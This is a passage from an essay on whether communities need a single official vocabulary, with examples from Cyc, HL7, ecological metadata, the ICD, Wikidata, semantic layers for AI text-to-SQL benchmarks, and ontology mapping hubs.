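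McCarthy moved the example to the Seabrook plant, on the East Coast. An engineering theory might imply that the plant is safe, given the default assumption that inspectors checked it properly. If another theory contains evidence that they did not, the inspections count as abnormal in the combined theory, and the conclusion no longer follows. No contradiction arises, because neither theory included an unconditional claim that the plant was safe or unsafe. McCarthy compared this to a debate in which each speaker replies "Yes, but…" and adds a fact that cancels one of the other's defaults.

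He conceded that nobody had shown that such logics could do everything Hewitt wanted, and he had no logical model of negotiation. One of Hewitt's examples shows a further limit. Two people who share an account holding $100 try to withdraw $70 and $80 at the same time. Vladimir Lifschitz, another logician, suggested treating the withdrawals as checks and telling the program to assume as few bad checks as possible. The program then finds two equally good solutions, each with one bad check, so the theory is consistent but doesn't determine whose check bounces.

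Neither Hewitt nor McCarthy was mainly concerned with words that have several meanings. The two sides at Diablo Canyon presumably mean much the same by "safe" and disagree about what an earthquake would do. The surgeon and the physiotherapist, by contrast, may agree on every fact about the warehouse worker, so it would be odd to treat her as an abnormal case of recovery. Once somebody notices that "recovered" has two meanings, splitting it into "wound closed" and "function restored" removes the contradiction without any new logic.

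Hewitt also asserted more than he proved. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thought that knowledge about a nuclear plant, or any other physical object, could form one consistent set of axioms. The builders of Cyc had already spent three years trying to formalize a much larger body of knowledge.

### Cyc and the obvious facts

Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984, with an initial budget of $50 million. They wanted to give computers the knowledge that writers leave out because every reader has it, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. By the time of Lenat's *CYC* (1995), the team had spent a century of working time on the project and entered about a million such statements by hand, using some 100,000 concepts. Lenat thought the result could become "a standard ontology underlying the World-Wide Web" and electronic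 commerce. Cyc would work out what a column labelled "INC" meant in an unfamiliar database, so that a user could combine it with data from elsewhere.

At first the Cyc team removed as much context as possible from each statement and put everything into one undivided pool. As the pool grew, they found it harder and harder to fit in each new rule. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, they divided the pool into hundreds of contexts, or microtheories. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, reports that the number of contexts later rose into the thousands.

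The notation for this is ist(*C*, *P*), which means that statement *P* is true in context *C*. Two statements that would contradict each other in a single pool can then sit in the same knowledge base:

- ist(*ordinary daylight*, "you can see other people's noses")
- ist(*total darkness*, "you cannot see anything")

To use a statement in another context, Cyc has to "lift" it, which means adding to it any assumptions that the new context does not share. For example, a context about infantry combat might include the default assumption that all people are men and the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. In a context that is neither military nor all-male, the rule has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife", because "everyone" referred to male infantry soldiers in the original context.

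Lifting, a form of mapping, took so much computation that the team only ever allowed trivial cases. As a result, Cyc could miss obvious conclusions. If one context held "if *P* then *Q*" and another held *P*, Cyc might not answer *Q* to a question asked in a third context, because it could not import both statements. Staff also had to choose the right context for every new entry. A wrong choice led to wrong answers, and staff who ignored the system ended up with a few enormous contexts.

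It was also hard to state all of a context's assumptions. Lenat listed more than twenty unstated conditions behind the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella." For example, the person must have a free hand, not be a baby and live after the invention of the umbrella, and the rain must not be the ammonia rain of Venus.

His proposed solution was to describe each context by its position on twelve dimensions, which he reached by listing more than a hundred and merging the most similar ones. Four of them cover time and place, both absolute ("Paris") and by type ("in bed"). The others are:

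- the culture of the people involved
- how specialised or secret the knowledge is
- the topic
- how much detail the context ignores
- who believes the content or wants it to be true
- how to settle arguments for and against a statement
- whether the support for the content is proof, observation or faith
- any local definitions, which Lenat called "let's"

Ten positions on each of the twelve dimensions would give a trillion possible contexts. But the dimensions are themselves a common vocabulary, which everyone who enters a fact has to apply in the same way. Somebody would have to decide whether the surgeon and the insurer differ in topic, culture or something else.

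Cyc supports Hewitt less than it seems to. Yuret found it remarkable that the engineers had kept so many statements consistent before they introduced microtheories. The engineers were also a single team writing down what Copeland describes as the common sense of a 20th-century Westerner, so they never had to impose a definition on independent communities with their own work. The microtheories mostly changed which statements held in which contexts and still shared the same concepts, so Cyc gave up on a single body of truths more than on a single vocabulary.

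The work of writing entries and searching a large knowledge base explains Cyc's trouble at least as well as contradiction does. Lenat wanted contexts partly to hold conflicting statements, but also because they made entries shorter and kept the program from searching facts about spiders' legs when someone asked about umbrellas. Copeland blamed poor philosophy instead. Cyc's designers defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so if all the gold in the universe vanished except for one man's gold teeth, the substance gold would be the set of his teeth. We can't separate these explanations using Lenat's accounts, because the knowledge base became larger, slower and more contradictory over the same years, and nobody built a second Cyc with better foundations for comparison.

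### A health standard that confused records with patients

The organisation Health Level Seven (HL7) writes standards for messages between healthcare computer systems. Earlier versions of its standard had split into dialects, so HL7 intended to make all messages conform to a single Reference Information Model (RIM), according to HL7 Watch (2007), a blog by critics of the standard. The RIM, which HL7's documents called "universally applicable", defined a few broad classes, such as Act and Role, with a long list of attributes. Designers would adapt these to each new field, from pharmacies to blood banks.

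HL7 adopted the approach in 1996. A decade later, Smith and Ceusters (2006), in *HL7 RIM*, wrote that the model had found few users and that HL7 should abandon it. They traced many of its problems to a confusion between things and records of things. The RIM's documentation gave a person or a dog as examples of a "LivingSubject", but allowed a LivingSubject only two states, "normal" and "nullified", the second for entries created in error. The model thus applied the status of a record to the living thing itself. "Stopping a medication" similarly meant both stopping the medication and changing its status in the record from "active" to "aborted". A doctor who receives the message needs to know which happened.

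The RIM also recorded observations rather than the things observed. Its users could not state that tissue around a tumor had swollen because fluid had built up. They had to enter a physician's observation of the swelling, another of the fluid, and a third statement linking the two. One argument for this practice, made for a related patient-record design, was that observers disagree, and "A said *p* and B said not-*p*" is not a contradiction. This is the same remedy of storing who said what. Smith and Ceusters point out that software then cannot draw ordinary conclusions about the tumor from statements about what physicians observed, even when one physician made all the observations of the same tumor. They would record plain facts and attach the author, time and source to each, with a way to quarantine errors. That works when one of the entries is wrong, but it does not help when a surgeon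 and a physiotherapist both use "recovered" correctly to mean different things.

The common model was also too loose to ensure common meanings. HL7 Watch's *HL7 is brooken* (2009) quotes Lloyd McKenzie, who wrote on an HL7 mailing list that turning a standard laboratory or pharmacy message into generic RIM form would be easy, but that there was not always a determinate way to convert it back because the constraints were too loose. By 2007 the critics were also reporting that the RIM itself existed in several dialects.

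One of HL7's defenders, a Dr Goossen, replied to the critics in HL7 Watch (2006) that they were looking in the wrong sections, and that another part of the standard already let clinicians link a diagnosis of pneumonia to the temperature, breathing and X-ray behind it. Ceusters and Smith (2009) report a rebuttal that attributed the inconsistencies to HL7's being a large volunteer organisation with no capacity to coordinate contributions from different sources. They thought this explained how the faults had arisen but did not answer the criticism. The explanation also fits Hewitt's account quite well, since the contradictions, in this case in the manual, came from many contributors working separately.

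Smith and Ceusters themselves supply several rival explanations. The model's attributes came from American hospital billing, so it left out disease processes and drug interactions, which nobody bills for. Adapting it to genomics meant deleting parts from a template designed for something very different. The documentation was poor and the standard was hard to learn. Balloting on its content was slow, and the voters included consultants who stood to earn money from a complicated standard. Any of these problems could have kept hospitals away even if every definition had been clear. Smith and Ceusters concentrate on the confusion between records and things, which is natural for specialists in ontology, but they give no evidence that it kept hospitals away.

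HL7 later developed a successor called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It has a small common core of record types, such as patients and observations, and users can add local extensions for whatever the core leaves out. This is close to a loose core that each community fills in, but FHIR is still a standard, and its users must accept both the core and the format for extensions. If the physiotherapists recorded stair climbing in an extension, the insurer's software could use it only if someone had programmed the software to interpret that extension. FHIR also uses more modern web technology than version 3, so even a large difference in uptake between the two would not show that the smaller core was responsible.

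### Ecologists and their units

The Ecological Metadata Language (EML) had a more modest aim. It standardizes metadata, the descriptions people need to understand someone else's measurements: who collected them, where, how and in what units. In this it resembles Grinnell's rules for labelling specimens, and it leaves scientists free to draw their own conclusions from the data.

EML's main intended user was the Long-Term Ecological Research Network, whose 26 American research sites range from hot deserts to Arctic tundra. Each site kept data in its own way, which made change across a continent hard to study. Software developers at a national center for ecological analysis in Santa Barbara wrote the first version of EML in 1997. In 2001 they presented a stable version to the information managers who look after each site's data, and the managers agreed to adopt it. Two years later, an inquiry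 found that none of the sites had fully implemented it, as Millerand and Bowker report in *Metadata Standards*. The managers had not used the developers' conversion tools.

Units of measurement were a large part of the problem. In *Making an Issue out of a Standard*, Millerand, Ribes and colleagues (2013) describe a manager they call Jane, who was trying to enter data on nutrients in water. Her site reported them in "microMoles", which EML did not list. When she asked the laboratory, she learned that the figures were in micromoles *per liter*, a concentration rather than an amount. Everyone at the site had understood the shorthand without questioning it. Another manager could not find a more general way to express "leaves per short shoot", a unit that makes sense for sea grass but not for most other plants.

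Even two units of the same size could differ in meaning. One manager explained to Millerand and Bowker that "micromoles per liter" and "micromolar" are equal in magnitude, but "micromolar" is correct only for dissolved substances, while the other term also covers particles. Software that treated them as interchangeable would get the numbers right but could still mislead a chemist.

The managers had voted for EML and continued to support it, so resistance to somebody else's definitions is a poor explanation for the trouble. The developers blamed the state of the sites' data and the managers' lack of training. They said that sites with well-organised databases converted fairly easily, while some of the others had to retype their descriptions or build a database first. In 2001 and 2002 they held training workshops. The managers replied that the standard was complex, the tools did not work and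 the network office had unrealistic expectations.

Money and time were also a problem, and would have been even if the standard's definitions had been perfect. The developers had grants to write the standard, but sites had to implement it on top of their normal work. Researchers were supposed to describe their own data in EML, which could double the work of entering it, and many declined. The benefit would go mainly to strangers who might one day reuse the data.

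Jane's case doesn't fit the developers' explanation well, because a tidy database can store the word "microMoles" as easily as a messy one. It also supports canonical definitions, since EML made her discover an ambiguity that would have misled anyone outside her site. Managers at one site wrote a spreadsheet template to convert their descriptions, and managers elsewhere borrowed it. Millerand and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trouble was collective rather than a failing of individual managers. They seem right, although the template could also have been popular just because the official tools were bad.

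The researchers were not neutral. One of them, Karen Baker, was the information manager for two of the sites, and the group acknowledges that it helped shape the managers' account of events. It also interviewed developers and scientists, and quotes the developers' view in their own words. But it conducted only ten interviews on the standard, and its fieldwork ran from 2004 to 2006, so it can't measure how much of the delay came from missing units and how much from a lack of money.

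The managers eventually began exchanging lists of their local units and, with help from one of EML's developers, turned them into an online dictionary. A prototype in August 2005 combined the lists of six sites. Managers could look up how to express a unit in EML, propose corrections to the standard's own list and add units it lacked. Millerand and Bowker call the dictionary a boundary object, and think the discussions needed to build it were worth more to the managers than the tool itself. The dictionary's success would not show which explanation of the earlier delay was correct, because it supplied missing definitions, a working tool and a reason for managers and developers to talk, all at the same time.

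## Which shared definitions have lasted, and what do they leave open?

The ecologists' confusion over micromoles wasted their time. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because of a confusion over units, which is a strong case for canonical definitions. When one team's numbers go straight into another team's calculation, nobody benefits from being free to read them differently. There is more room for disagreement about diseases and genes, yet official vocabularies for both have lasted for decades.

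### A number with one right reading

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars. During the flight, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to take spin out of its flywheels, and each firing also nudged it off course. Engineers sent the navigators a file with the strength of each nudge. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to this file. The written specification required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds. The navigators assumed that the file met the specification, so they underestimated every nudge by a factor of 4.45, the number of newtons in a pound of force.

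Each error was small, but sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar panel, so the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The errors built up for nine months. The navigators aimed to pass 226 kilometers above the planet. An hour before arrival, their estimate had dropped to as little as 110 kilometers, still above the 80-kilometer minimum the spacecraft could survive. When they recalculated with the right units after losing contact, they got an altitude of 57 kilometers.

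NASA had a canonical definition and still lost the spacecraft. An official unit helps only if someone checks that the numbers are in it. The investigators listed eight contributing causes, including an understaffed and undertrained navigation team and inadequate testing of the ground software. For months, people on the project had noticed that different ways of calculating the path disagreed, but they reported it only informally.

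Labelling the file's figures "pound-seconds" would also have prevented the accident, provided the navigators' software had read the label and multiplied by 4.45. The accident is therefore better evidence that units must be explicit and checked than that everyone must use the same ones. But most terms can't be converted exactly as units can, and there is no such conversion between what the surgeon and the physiotherapist mean by "recovered".

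### Counting deaths the same way everywhere

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the list of codes that governments use to report what people die of. If France and Japan use the same code for a stroke, a researcher can compare their death rates from stroke without first checking how each country defines it. International committees have revised the list about once a decade since the 1890s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) now maintains it. The eleventh edition took effect in 2022. Bowker and Star studied the tenth edition and the Geneva archives of earlier revisions for *Sorting Things Out* (1999).

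When an old record doesn't define its labels, even specialists in classification can only guess at their meaning. Bowker and Star mention a British list from 1650 on which, as they read it, 31 people "succumbed to wolves". They may well have misread the entry, because England had probably had no wild wolves for over a century by then, and "wolf" was also a name for an ulcerous growth.

The committees settled on definitions without persuading everyone. In the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes for one group of lymphomas follow a scheme that sought common ground among several rival classifications, and the manual warns that exact equivalents are not always possible. Some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death, but WHO's doctors do not. A clerk can code such a death as a "non-existent disease", which keeps the total complete without settling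 the argument. Another committee had to decide how many attempted breaths, and what weight, separate a live birth from a stillbirth. Statisticians need such a threshold to count them, but it gives people who disagree about when life begins no reason to change their minds.

Every list also needs residual categories. The ICD's designers put "not elsewhere classified" in many places on the list but never at the top level. If a doctor knows that a patient died of heart disease but can't say which kind, the death still counts as heart disease. A single large "other" category would lose that information, and the losses would probably be worst in countries with the fewest diagnostic tests. Bowker and Star see this placement as a way to keep the effects of uncertainty as local as possible.

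The size of census forms and the patience of doctors limited the list of diseases as much as medicine did. The original list had about 200 diseases because that was how many would fit on the large census sheets of the time. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which makes about 34 million possible pairs. Most doctors find filling out a death certificate boring, and a complete guide to doing it would have needed 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each.

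Shared codes do not guarantee accurate data. Studies of death certificates repeatedly find that doctors favor certain codes, which differ by region, and that autopsy results often differ from the certificate. When the family will see the form, a doctor may record a suicide as a stroke. Some countries therefore use two documents, a public certificate for the funeral and an anonymous one for the statistics. So a difference between two countries' figures may partly reflect how their doctors fill in forms.

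Users also don't have to believe in an official category to use it. Bowker and Star describe an academic in the United States whose insurance paid for some psychotherapy if her therapist gave a diagnosis from the American manual of mental disorders. The two settled on "obsessive-compulsive", which sounded serious enough for the insurer and would not harm an academic's career. A count of such diagnoses therefore partly measures what insurers will pay for.

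The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives hospitals a shared code for each diagnosis but leaves open what counts as recovery. A surgeon, a physiotherapist and an insurer can all use the same code for a warehouse worker's broken ankle, even if they disagree about whether she has recovered.

### Labels for genes

Biologists who study different species often use different words for the same process in a cell, or the same word for different processes. In 1998 the groups that ran the fruit fly, mouse and yeast databases started the Gene Ontology to provide common labels. The labels describe what a gene's product does, which larger process it contributes to and where in the cell it works. Each label has a permanent identifier, a written definition and stated relations to other labels. The label for the bud of a yeast cell is "cellular bud", so programs can distinguish it from a flower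 bud.

The ontology leaves open which labels apply to a particular gene. Curators attach a label to a gene, cite the paper that supports it and add a code for the kind of evidence, such as a direct experiment or a resemblance to another gene. A biologist who distrusts evidence from resemblance can filter out the labels that rely on it. A consortium of curators adds, merges or retires labels as biologists learn more.

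This is easier than the ecologists' task because specialist curators do much of the labelling, whereas the ecologists relied on researchers. It also helps that species inherited many of their genes from common ancestors, so a label for a yeast protein's function often fits the related human protein.

### Wikidata and the one-truth problem

Wikidata is a database that anyone can edit. It supplies facts to Wikipedia's many language editions. According to a critical op-ed in The Signpost (2015), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, the German Wikimedia chapter developed Wikidata with a donation of 1.3 million euros, and Denny Vrandečić led the original team. Volunteers maintain most of the content.

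In April 2012, six months before Wikidata launched, the geographer Mark Graham warned in *The Atlantic* that it would impose one truth on all the language editions of Wikipedia. Mark (2012), a member of a life-science data mailing list, passed the article on, unsure whether Graham's problem was real but agreeing that there is no "one ontology to rule them all". The idea that one vocabulary could serve everyone still had powerful supporters, and grant reviewers had recently called the view that no single vocabulary could "highly controversial" and unfit for funding.

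Wikidata can store statements that conflict. If a government and its opponents publish different populations for a disputed territory, editors can enter both figures, each with its date and source. They can also rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Yuret discussed a similar remedy for contradictory databases, which was to store who said what. Wikidata adds the ranking so that a program can still give an answer.

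The ranking brings back part of Graham's problem. A standard query returns only the preferred statements if there are any, so whoever sets the rank decides what most users see. Many statements also lacked sources. According to a figure users were discussing in 2015, only about 20% of Wikidata's statements had a reference. Vrandečić objected in a comment in The Signpost (2015) that Wikipedia was worse, citing the introduction to its article on the anarchist Emma Goldman, which had three references for well over 15 claims. But Wikipedia introductions are a poor sample, because they summarize the article and often leave the references to the body. References also matter more for Wikidata, because its defence against Graham depends on readers being able to weigh conflicting figures, and they cannot do that without knowing where the figures came from.

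Ranks and sources don't help when communities disagree about what an entry describes. For example, *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* explains that English Wikipedia separates the geographic region of Tibet from the Tibet Autonomous Region, a political unit, while other editions draw the distinction differently. To link articles across languages, Wikidata has to treat them as being about the same thing. Editors can record two populations for Tibet, but they must first decide which Tibet the entry describes.

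Graham's warning seems right about these links, but "impose" seems too strong for the statements because each Wikipedia edition can still decide how much of Wikidata to display. The discussion of Tibet, which draws on later research by Heather Ford and Graham, shows that meanings can shift when data move between communities, but not how often this happens.

### One official "revenue" for AI agents

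Companies now face the same choice when employees ask AI agents about company data. A sales department may count revenue when a customer signs, while a finance department may count it when the goods ship. An agent asked for last month's revenue has to choose one definition to write the database query.

The usual remedy is a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables, including canonical definitions of each measure. In an example for car dealers from Pillai's *GROUND* (2026), "service revenue" means what customers paid for labor and parts, counting only posted lines on closed repair orders for retail customers at active dealers. A query that omits one of these conditions still runs and returns a plausible number.

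In September 2025 the data company Snowflake, together with Salesforce, dbt Labs and others, announced the Open Semantic Interchange, promising a universal framework for companies' fragmented definitions (Snowflake, 2025). The partners had published a first specification by January 2026, when Connors (2026) described it for dbt Labs in *What the Open Semantic Interchange (OSI) spec means for metrics*. By July the project had entered the incubator of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, as Ossie. Snowflake's *Apache Ossie (Incubating)* (2026) reports more than 50 participating organisations.

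Ossie sets a standard format for definitions so that a company's different tools can all read them. Each company still decides what "revenue" means, much as FHIR leaves local extensions to its users. Some members want to go further, and Apache Ossie has announced a working group that aims to align terms across banking, insurance and asset management. If the group tries to agree on the meanings themselves, it will face a problem like HL7's.

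A common format also won't show that a definition has changed. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that a company can revise a measure and upgrade the format independently. A system that tracks only the format's version could repeat Oregon's mistake with "recovered" by putting two different counts under one label.

### Do official definitions improve the answers?

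Researchers have tested this by giving a model the same questions with and without definitions and comparing its results with an expert's. Three of these tests come from companies that sell semantic products. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) is from data.world, Rumiantsau and Fokeev's *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) is from Cube, and Ganz and Perigaud's *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (2026) is from dbt Labs. Two more come from companies that use such databases. Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*, used GlaxoSmithKline's records of drug side effects. Pillai, an engineer at Cox Automotive, designed a system and tested it on public complaints about car safety.

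| Test | Questions | Model | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* | insurance | GPT-4 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Painter and colleagues | 60, drug safety | GPT-4 | 8.3% | 78.3% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 99, retail | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | 11, insurance, 20 runs each | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1–90.0% | 98.2–100% |
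| Pillai | 40, car safety | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 68%, or 100% with further rules and checks |

Definitions helped in every test, and two examples show why. Cube's retail database recorded the stock in each shop every day, and models without the definitions often added the daily figures together and reported about a thousand times too much stock. At GlaxoSmithKline, a user asked how many follow-up letters had gone out to patients. The database has no field for letters, so staff file them as attachments under a label containing "FU Attempt", which even a very capable model could hardly guess from the table names.

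The size of the benefit is much less certain. For each question, Painter and colleagues' software passed GPT-4 only seven extracts of about 1,000 characters. Without the definitions, those extracts came from a 290-page description of the database, so they may not have come from the right page. A third version of the test kept only the 33 relevant tables and still gave no definitions. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev (who mistakenly credit the study to Bayer), half the questions then failed, compared with 78% with the full description and 8% with the definitions. Part of the improvement therefore came from shortening the text.

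Ganz and Perigaud's results depend heavily on the tables. With the original tables, models that wrote their own queries got 64.5% right, and models that used the semantic layer got 72.7%. The layer could not handle three of the eleven questions, but it returned an error message for these instead of a wrong number. Ganz and Perigaud then had a model design three extra tables so that the layer could answer all eleven. The new tables raised the models' own queries to between 84% and 90%, a bigger gain than the further 8 to 16 points that the definitions added. Since the model designed the tables around the test questions, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of performance on questions that nobody anticipated.

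Better models have also narrowed the gap. On the original tables, the semantic layer's lead fell from 28 points with GPT-4 in 2023 to 8 points with early 2026 models. Newer models can make better guesses about ordinary conventions, but no model can deduce a private convention that appears nowhere in its input.

Pillai's test is the most interesting, because definitions alone barely improved the model's accuracy. They cut the share of queries that left out a required condition from 73% to zero, but correct answers rose only from 65% to 68%. A third of the queries still included complaints about manufacturers that the user had no permission to see. Pillai's full system gave the model the access rules, checked each query against them and sent faulty ones back. It got 100% of answers right, and 97% in three later runs.

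Pillai concludes that only enforcement works, but the simpler version never received the access rules, so it had little chance of following them. In a companion test on invented data, the full system sent back queries for only 9 of 82 questions. The extra information probably prevented most errors and the checks caught the rest, as a check on the Mars file might have done. But the checks did not stop the model from making up a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs. The term had no official definition, so the model should have refused.

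All five tests count an answer as correct if it matches a reference answer based on the official meaning. In Cube's test, "sales" meant online sales unless the question stated otherwise. A shop manager who asked about sales would get a number that left out sales made in the shop, and the test would mark it correct. These results show that models answer more consistently with official definitions, which matters a great deal to an auditor. Nobody tested whether departments with different meanings of "revenue" were better off with a single one.

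### What the survivors have in common

The ICD, the Gene Ontology and Wikidata all settle how to record something and leave many conclusions to their users. Doctors can doubt a diagnosis, biologists can reject a type of evidence, and Wikidata's editors can enter a rival figure. The ICD has residual categories for awkward cases, the Gene Ontology has evidence codes, and Wikidata has lower ranks. People keep revising all three, which takes money or a steady supply of volunteers.

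But these features don't guarantee survival. The Ecological Metadata Language had similar ones, and its adoption still stalled. HL7 had committees and regular revisions. A list of survivors is a biased sample because it omits vocabularies that had the same features and disappeared.

A definition's survival may not be a sign of its quality. Bowker and Star argue that there is "no natural law that the best standard shall win". Some win because they had better marketing or built on what people already used, and afterwards they are expensive to change. Governments that dropped the International Classification of Diseases could no longer easily compare their new statistics with more than a century of earlier ones, so they would probably keep it even if somebody designed a better list.

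## When is a common vocabulary cheaper than translation?

Communities that keep their own words avoid the work of switching to a common vocabulary, but they have to translate. Engineers usually argue for a common vocabulary by counting the mappings that translation requires.

### Counting the mappings

If *n* communities each keep their own vocabulary, translating directly between every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-way mappings. Mapping each vocabulary to a common hub takes only *n*. Five vocabularies need 10 pairwise mappings or 5 to a hub, and fifty need 1,225 or 50. *FAIR 2.0* (2024), a proposal for making scientific data easier to combine, makes the same comparison for eight vocabularies, which need 28 mappings or 8. Designers need one set of mappings for the terms and another of the same size for the record layouts.

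The hospital's surgeons, physiotherapists and insurers would need three mappings whether they translated directly between each pair of groups or mapped each group to a common vocabulary. With the common vocabulary, somebody would also have to build and maintain it.

Hubs are also supposed to make growth easier. According to *The Requirements for Ontologies in Medical Data Integration* (2007), a new data source can join a hub without changes to the existing mappings. This argument and the count both assume that two mappings through a hub can replace one direct mapping. Whether they can depends on how the terms are related.

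### Narrower, broader, equivalent, incompatible

Logicians write a mapping as a set of bridge rules, each of which relates a term in one ontology to a term in another. Four relations cover most needs:

- *Narrower than.* The physiotherapist's "recovered" is narrower than the surgeon's if every patient who walks, climbs and lifts as before also has a healed wound.
- *Broader than.* The surgeon's "recovered" is then broader than the physiotherapist's.
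- *Equivalent to.* The surgeon's "recovered" is equivalent to "wound closed" in the clinic's records.
- *Incompatible with.* The surgeon's "recovered" is incompatible with "open wound" in the clinic's records.

*Distributed First Order Logic* (2015), which develops a logic for linked databases, defines the first two relations with sets. Let *A* be the patients the clinic calls recovered and *B* those the surgeon calls recovered, and let *r* match each patient in the clinic's database to the same patient in the surgeon's. The clinic's term is narrower if *r*(*A*) ⊆ *B* and broader if *r*(*A*) ⊇ *B*. The terms are equivalent if both hold and incompatible if *r*(*A*) and *B* have no patient in common.

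These rules let a program draw conclusions in one direction only. It can infer from the physiotherapist's "recovered" that the wound has closed, but it can't infer from the surgeon's "recovered" whether the patient can climb stairs. None of the four relations holds between the physiotherapist's meaning and the insurer's. The warehouse worker at her desk has recovered by the insurer's definition but not by the physiotherapist's, and a retired patient who climbs stairs as well as ever may meet the physiotherapist's definition without ever going back to work. The two meanings only overlap, so a program can't infer either from the other.

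The communities don't have to agree on the rules. Vouros and Santipantakis (2013) explain in *Combining Ontologies with Correspondences and Link Relations* that a bridge rule holds from one ontology's point of view, and the other side may reject it. The clinic can decide how to read the surgeon's entries without the surgeon's agreement.

Many published mappings are two-column files that pair terms without recording whether they are equivalent or merely related, as Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*. One such file might match "limb" in an ontology of human anatomy to "limb" in one that covers many species. Their proposed standard requires entries for the relation and for how someone established it, with optional entries for the author, the date and the degree of confidence. It also recognises a "close match",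 for terms that are interchangeable in some searches. A close match might be good enough for finding a patient's file but not for deciding whether to discharge the patient.

The relation also determines whether a hub can replace direct mappings. If the clinic's term is narrower than the hub's, and the hub's is narrower than the surgeon's, then the clinic's is narrower than the surgeon's, provided that matching patients in two steps gives the same result as matching them directly. But if the hub has only the loose term "has reached the goal of care", and both local terms are narrower than that, a program can't infer how the local terms relate to each other, just as it can't infer whether any dogs are cats from the fact that both are animals. A loose core may help people cooperate, but it makes a poor hub for translation. A hub can reduce 1,225 mappings to 50 only if its terms are precise enough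 to match the local ones.

### When every pair works and the hub fails

Even precise mappings can conflict once they share a hub. In *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, Rovai (2026) tested mappings from the Information Exchange Standard, an ontology for exchanging information across the British government, to thirteen other ontologies. A reasoning program checked each merged pair for contradictions and for any new relations the merger forced between terms of the same original vocabulary, which would change the terms' meaning.

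Mappings to three building ontologies passed when Rovai tested them one at a time. When he merged all three, five classes in one of them, Brick, could no longer have any members, because "floor" had been used in two senses. In the government ontology's building extension, a floor is a part of the structure that people walk on. In Brick it is a level of a building, such as a basement. A human reviewer had accepted the match between them, and nothing in either ontology contradicted it. But another of the merged ontologies, the Building Topology Ontology, has a rule that nothing can be both a building component and a space. After the merge, every basement had to be both, so the class of basements could have no members.

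Rovai removed the faulty match, and the hub passed. It then produced 290 links between the other ontologies that nobody had written down, for example that Brick's kitchens and offices count as spaces in the Building Topology Ontology. He checked a random sample of eight and found no errors. These links are a benefit of the hub, but the case also shows that a new vocabulary can disturb existing mappings, because the match on "floor" looked harmless until a third ontology joined. Somebody therefore has to retest the whole hub whenever a vocabulary joins, although the reasoner took less than two seconds here.

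Some conflicts come from the standards themselves. In another of Rovai's hubs, two published standards contradicted each other before he added any mapping, so the hub could include only one of them.

A hub can also pass the test and still be wrong. The reasoner found no contradiction in matching two senses of "event", although in one ontology an event takes time and has participants, while in the other it is an instantaneous boundary. It would also find no contradiction in a rule equating the surgeon's "recovered" with the physiotherapist's, unless one of the hospital's vocabularies contained a statement that conflicted with the rule.

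### Precise words for frequent cases

Engineers who count mappings take the vocabularies as given. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) explains why groups benefit from different vocabularies. A 2006 draft illustrates the model with a general practitioner who refers patients to a specialist. The two doctors can learn only *K* technical words, and each word covers a set of possible problems. When the specialist receives a word, she still has to find out which of those problems the patient has, which takes longer the more problems the word covers. If word *k* covers *n*ₖ problems and the practitioner uses it with probability *p*ₖ, the average cost of a referral is the sum of *p*ₖ*d*(*n*ₖ) over all words, where *d*(*n*ₖ) is the cost of searching among *n*ₖ problems.

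The best code has precise words for frequent problems and lumps rare ones together. A group with different frequent problems would find the same code slow, so two groups that want to help each other have three choices: keep separate codes and give up on working together, adopt a common code and describe their own cases less precisely, or keep separate codes and pay a translator.

Crémer and colleagues show that a common code becomes more attractive as the gains from cooperation grow, as imprecision does less harm, and as the groups' cases become more alike. If a translator is cheap enough, hiring one is best when imprecision does enough harm to justify local codes but not enough to wipe out the gains from cooperation.

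In their model, a vocabulary that two groups only partly share is never the best choice. Anyone who deals with both groups has to learn both dialects, and every word that serves only one group takes up memory that a shared word could have used. The economists admit that this result is too strong, since a manager can often learn more words than the staff. The result applies even less to an AI system, which can easily store fifty vocabularies, although the people who read its answers can't learn that many.

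In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq and killed everyone on board. The Air Force understood "aircraft" to include helicopters, but Army pilots did not, so they didn't think they were breaking the order about aircraft in the no-fly zone. The fighter pilots expected no American helicopters there. The two services had also interpreted the rules for electronic identification signals differently, so the word was not the only cause.

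This example doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, everyone knows which code a message is in, so a broad word takes extra time to interpret but never misleads. The Army and the Air Force used one word with two meanings, and each assumed the other meant the same thing it did. That can be worse than having a common code or two codes that everyone knows are separate. The model also leaves out incentives. An insurer that stops paying when a patient has recovered has reasons to prefer one definition besides saving the staff time.

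### An example with four patient states

A small invented example quantifies the choice. A hospital ward and a rehabilitation clinic both describe patients as being in one of four states, A to D, and their staff can remember only two words for these states. Each word requires one check for every state it covers. The most common state is A on the ward and D at the clinic, with 70% of patients in each case, and each of the other three states accounts for 10%. The two groups send equal numbers of reports.

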